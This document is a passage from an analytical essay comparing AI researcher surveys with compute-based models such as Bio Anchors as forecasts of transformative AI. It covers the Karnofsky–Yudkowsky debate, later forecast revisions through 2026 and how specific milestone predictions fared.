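Karnofsky described Davidson's figures as lower than his own, "but not much lower". This understates the gap for 2060. Moving from Davidson's 13% to Karnofsky's 50% requires further evidence that is about seven times as likely if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't. Since Karnofsky thought the survey was potentially not very informative, most of that evidence had to come from Bio Anchors.

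Two reports dealt with economic growth. In one, David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extrapolated the world economy's long acceleration and got explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The second, on whether growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100, found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. Karnofsky used the reports to answer people who think that an economy growing by a few percent a year could not change so fast. He did not use either as a forecast of AI.

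The last report reviewed earlier forecasts of AI. It found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now often exaggerate how much there was. A second wave in the early 1980s focused more on commercial software for narrow tasks. Karnofsky concluded that past hype gave little reason to dismiss careful forecasts today, though it also gives no reason to believe a particular date.

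### Bounding the date

Many readers objected that nobody would build AI the way Cotra's calculations describe. Karnofsky agreed in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The calculations assume that transformative AI comes from one enormous training run and that computation is the only obstacle, and he thought both assumptions were probably wrong. He expected narrow AI systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and become broader until some combination of them could automate science.

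He therefore used Bio Anchors to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend, rather than to identify the most likely year, which he did not think it could do. Cotra projected that companies could afford training runs about as large as anyone had reason to think necessary by 2060, and researchers would by then have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be at least "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by that date. He could sympathise with any probability from 10% to 50% for its arrival by 2036, 25% to 75% by 2060, and one-third to 90% by 2100.

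The argument supports the lower ends of these probability ranges better than the upper ends. If an expensive route will be available by 2060, that is a reason not to put the probability by then very low, but it doesn't rule out a cheaper route by 2030. Karnofsky argued informally against going above 50% for 2036, saying that every story he had heard depended on several uncertain things going right and that he saw no particular reason to expect a wholly new approach within 15 years.

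Karnofsky also turned an impression into a number, as the survey's respondents did, rather than taking his 50% for 2060 straight from the model. He explained that "mildly surprised" would normally mean a probability of 60–65%, and that he lowered it because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, thought that estimates based on the brain could not constrain the date of human-level AI at all. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain does 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010 and predicted human-level AI for around the same time. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not. Moravec could extrapolate only how much computation would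 be available. Yudkowsky argued that the date also depends on how well researchers understand intelligence and how much computation they need at a given level of understanding.

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had made the same mistake with a bigger number. He expected the builders of AI to use computation so differently from brains or evolution that comparing the amounts would be pointless. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would conclude from this that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He was also suspicious of Cotra's median forecast of 30 years, because according to an old joke called Platt's law, AI is always forecast to be 30 years away. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did but offered few numbers, as Scott Alexander notes in his essay on the dispute, *Biological Anchors* (2022).

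Karnofsky replied that Cotra claimed only that by the time a crude, expensive method of building AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have used it or found a cheaper one. She had not assumed that anyone would use the crude method itself. A better design would bring the date forward, so her median is a soft upper limit.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this and answered that the expensive route might not work. He suspected that a brain-sized model built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that route would probably work, given decades of further innovation. He also defended Moravec, arguing that if transformative AI arrives by around 2060, Moravec's 1988 guess of "2010 to 2020" was better than the view of the many people who thought it too remote to consider.

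Karnofsky's reply answers the point about different designs, because a design that needs less computing power would not undermine an upper limit. But he also conceded that Bio Anchors offers no argument against expecting AI sooner for other reasons. This matters because, as Cotra told Filan, the biggest question for Open Philanthropy's decisions was whether transformative AI had a real chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years.

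### Judgement in the models

Bio Anchors avoids the survey's contradictions. The medians of Cotra's anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, but she presented the anchors as rival hypotheses and gave each a probability, which is a consistent way to express uncertainty. Readers who disagree with a weight can change it and see how the forecast date changes.

However, the date depends heavily on choices that have little evidence behind them. The lifetime anchor starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a factor she said she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", because existing models need far more data than people do. She then gave less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since one of them would probably have trained such a model if those amounts were enough, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

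The horizon length, H, is even more sensitive. Cotra considered a simple model in which a share q of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on. H is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. At the rates of progress in the earlier calculation, that difference alone would move the date by about 20 years.

Cotra told Filan that weighting the anchors was the "most subjective and fraught part" of the work. When she tried equal weights as a check, the median hardly changed, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years was quite different. Bio Anchors was therefore least stable in its near-term forecasts, which mattered most to a funder worried about the near future. The survey had the opposite weakness, since its wording affected the 50% dates much more than the 10% dates.

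Outside review could not remove this problem. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* lists seven reviewers of Bio Anchors, including Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and describes them as credible. But Cotra said that nearly all the criticism she received was about how she weighted the anchors. Some people thought the lifetime anchor would turn out to be right, and others thought that nothing smaller than the evolution anchor would be enough. Reviewers could correct the biology or the arithmetic, but in 2020 nobody could measure which anchor was right.

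Roodman, who reviewed an early draft in April 2020, objected to Cotra's averaging of the anchors' probability distributions. He regarded the anchors as uncertain measurements of one quantity, which a Bayesian would combine by multiplying the distributions. Suppose two equally uncertain, bell-shaped estimates are centred on 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. Averaging them leaves two separate peaks, while multiplying them produces one peak near 10³⁴·⁵, an amount that is unlikely under both estimates. Roodman wanted Cotra to work out why the anchors disagreed and, if possible, to merge them into one framework, rather than combine them mechanically.

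Averaging seems right for mutually exclusive anchors, since the first transformative model cannot need both a short horizon and a long one. But averaging doesn't resolve the disagreement, so the answer depends on the weights.

Karnofsky also weighted the sources in his table to reach his overall forecast. The red-team critique tried to reconstruct that forecast by fitting curves to the 2036 and 2100 figures from the survey, Bio Anchors and Davidson's report. The curves gave between 11% and 42% for 2060, all below his 50%. The critique did not count this against him, partly because the curves were less accurate for the middle years. One version weighted each source by how narrow its curve was, which gave Bio Anchors 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and Davidson 5%. But a narrow curve indicates confidence rather than accuracy, so these weights can't replace the ones Karnofsky left out.

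In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky said he knew several people who had drawn their own conclusions from Cotra's analysis and expected transformative AI within 15 years or less. His own median was 40 years away. Disagreement between people is different from contradiction within a survey, but if people who had thought hard about the same model could end up 25 years apart, survey answers that differ by decades are weak evidence that the respondents weren't thinking.

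## Which has held up better, the surveys or the models?

The 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2061, and Bio Anchors gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Karnofsky trusted the model more but settled on about 2060, so discounting the survey barely changed his estimate. As of late 2026, all three dates look too late to most people who publish forecasts. The model has held up better in one respect, because critics could identify its most inaccurate input and replace it. They can't correct a survey answer that way, though repeating the survey did show that researchers had changed their minds.

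### How the dates moved

| Forecast made | Source and event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2061 |
| 2020 | Bio Anchors, transformative AI | about 2050 |
| 2021 | Karnofsky, transformative AI | about 2060 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2060 |
| 2022 | Cotra, transformative AI | 2040 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2047 |
| 2023 | Metaculus, a public forecasting site, general AI | 2039 |
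| 2025 | Metaculus, general AI | 2031 |

Cotra brought her date forward before the surveyed researchers did. The 2022 survey, open from June to early August, still gave a date of 2060. That August, she moved her own date up to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. The researchers' date changed only in the next survey, a year after the release of ChatGPT.

She moved her forecast ten years earlier partly because deep learning had kept improving without hitting an obvious obstacle, and because she now thought that training on short tasks was more likely to be enough. She also expected early commercial success to attract money and speed up research. But part of the change came from lowering the bar to AI that could take over AI research itself, so not all of it reflects new evidence about the event she first forecast.

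More recent figures from either author are harder to find. Scott Alexander guessed in February 2026 that Cotra's dates were "probably even shorter now". When Grace and colleagues compared published forecasts in October 2025, they still listed Karnofsky's 2021 forecast of 2060.

That comparison also depends heavily on which model a person picks. Bio Anchors gave 2052, the earliest date of the five models in their list. A model based on simulating whole brains gave 2064, two others (including Davidson's) gave dates after 2100, and one that counted the insights researchers still needed gave a date after 3000. Someone who ignored surveys and trusted models in general would have ended up further from today's forecasts than the survey was.

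Forecasts made in late 2026 give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly meaning that a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

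The AI Futures Project works mainly with models, and its record shows how unstable they still are. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group changed how it estimated the computation needed for such a system. It had relied on the length of coding task that AI can complete, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what length would be enough.

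Three months later, evidence emerged against the new version too. Even its most aggressive setting had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of that size from a report by METR, which tests AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. The biggest reason for the new dates is therefore an expert estimate with a wide margin. METR's staff had studied the question far longer than a survey respondent would, but their estimate was also an impression expressed as a number.

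### What Bio Anchors got wrong

Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, drawing on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model by Tom Davidson. The important quantity is effective compute, the computation available for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew about 10.7-fold a year.

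Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. She also didn't account for companies running each training job for longer, which made a smaller difference. Her forecasts of how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper were close.

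A simplified example shows what this does to a date. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so a system that needs 10³⁵ is 12 powers of ten away. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the gap closes in 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years:

| Yearly growth | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | about 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | about 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because her assumptions imply slower growth after 2025, about 2.5-fold a year. Five years of growth at 3.6-fold a year, followed by 2.5-fold a year, would close the gap in the late 2040s, near her published median. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training computation to slow, although AI that automates research could offset the slowdown.

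Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The two horizon lengths in Cotra's simple model, 15 minutes and 4.4 years, give training computation estimates that differ by a factor of about 100,000. At the rates she assumed, cheaper computation and better algorithms would take about 20 years to make up that difference, or about 13 years if budgets also grew. At 10.7-fold annual growth, it takes about five years. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out anyway, so using only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

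Cotra had warned readers about the weak input, algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any of the model's other three main components. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built.

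Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it was only part of the problem. Halving every 16 months means a 1.7-fold gain each year, still well short of threefold. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

The model's range of likely dates was also too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices when it should have used ranges. Partly as a result, Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time of Alexander's review. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but few could have known which one to distrust. The blogger Nostalgebraist did notice that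 the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, but he treated this as a side issue.

Davidson's version of the method allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox's update corrected the growth rates to match measurements, which moved it to 2030. Alexander takes this as a success for the method, noting that 2030 "matches the current vibes". But agreement with current opinion does not show that 2030 is right, especially since the people who hold that opinion have seen the same growth figures.

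The stronger point in Cotra's favour is that AI improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as she had assumed. Yudkowsky thought a wholly new approach might make her calculations obsolete. No such approach has appeared, although his expectation of an earlier date now looks better than hers.

### Forecasts of single tasks

The surveys also asked when AI would manage particular tasks, and some of those dates have passed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded 32 such milestones in 2023. By his count, the 2016 respondents placed six too early and six too late. They predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range.

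The 2022 respondents did much worse on the same questions. By the time Alexander graded the forecasts, nine milestones had been reached, all earlier than the median forecast. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early. ChatGPT reached five of the nine about three months after the survey closed, while the median forecasts for those five had been four to ten years. Respondents also predicted that AI would win at top-level poker in 2027, though an AI system had already done so in 2019.

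The absence of late milestones in that round means little, because the earliest median date was 2024 and nothing could yet be overdue. The size of the forecasting errors is more informative. Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the tasks respondents expected AI to master first and the tasks it did master first.

He suspects that the good result from 2016 was partly luck. In both rounds, respondents put tasks that sounded moderately hard about five to ten years away. That happened to be right in 2016, but by 2022 some of those tasks were months away or already done. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later. Grace and colleagues report a similar shift. Of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, despite the progress in between. This pattern is better evidence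 than the framing gaps for Karnofsky's suspicion about careless answers, because it comes from comparing the answers with events.

Some milestones are overdue. The median forecasts in the 2016 survey were 2020 for Angry Birds and for beating the best StarCraft players, 2021 for beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and about 2022 for folding laundry and for telephone banking. AI had done none of these when Alexander graded the list in 2023. But it is hard to call these forecasts wrong, because the survey defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year "if they chose to", and laboratories may have preferred to spend their money on things other than Angry Birds. The StarCraft milestone also requires the system to play from video of the screen.

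### Research mathematics

The largest error in the other direction was in mathematics. In 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem within 27 years, or by about 2050. Grace and colleagues specified that the system would receive a list of problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and have to solve one "without more input from humans". The corresponding date for proving publishable theorems was about 2045, and a system would have to do this "routinely and autonomously", including "generating the theorems to prove".

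On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, found with the company's model Claude. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI then each released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s.

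The Riemann proof does not meet the survey's strict wording, because Alpöge guided the approach much of the way. OpenAI's October results fit the wording better, since the model started from a list and mostly worked without further help. If they count, the milestone arrived about 24 years early. It is less clear whether AI has met the definition for publishable theorems, because OpenAI's staff chose the problems.

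Respondents also got the order of events wrong. They expected HLMI to arrive before AI solved a long-standing problem, but AI solved such problems when it still could not do much of what HLMI requires, including physical work.

### Benchmarks and training costs

Cotra's evidence that researchers underestimate progress came from Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest, which he reviewed in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). Professional forecasters had predicted that by mid-2022 the best system would score about 13% on competition mathematics problems, but it scored about 50%. They predicted 57% on a broad knowledge test, and the result was about 67%. Progress was slightly faster than forecast on a video-recognition benchmark and slower than forecast on one that measured resistance to deliberately misleading images.

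The contest tested professional forecasters, so it supports Cotra's claim about researchers only indirectly. Steinhardt said that the forecasters had expected faster progress than he did, and that he probably expected faster progress than the typical researcher. The comparison with researchers therefore relies on his impression of his colleagues, though he is well placed to judge them.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison with Bio Anchors. In 2022 it collected forecasts from 88 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, and from dozens of subject experts. Some questions matched Cotra's inputs, and in 2023 Rose Hadshar, who worked on the tournament, compared the forecasts with Cotra's figures. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by 2030 was around $100 million, whereas Cotra's assumptions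 imply more than $5 billion. Using the superforecasters' answers in her model would have moved its date decades later. Cotra turned out to be close on spending, so on this input a researcher who had studied the subject did much better than people selected for forecasting skill.

### Why nobody can score the headline dates yet

Neither HLMI nor transformative AI has arrived, and when they do, their arrival may not show whether the survey or the model was more accurate. The 2016 survey gave about a 20% chance of HLMI by 2036, and Bio Anchors gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by then. If both arrived in 2030, the two forecasts would score nearly the same. The forecast from the survey's question about occupations would score worse, because respondents gave full automation only a 10% chance by 2036.

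The events may also come years apart. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be close to Karnofsky's PASTA and would make his 2060 date look very late. It would not show whether the researchers' date for HLMI was right, because HLMI also requires machines to do physical jobs such as wiring a new house, which the researchers expected AI to manage in about 2040.

Accuracy over a year or two doesn't help much in choosing between long-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how soon high scores will lead to machines that can do everything.

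Even a clear miss would be only weak evidence that the forecasting method was bad. A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2050 thinks it is as likely as not to happen by then, so a single early arrival isn't enough to tell a bad method from bad luck.
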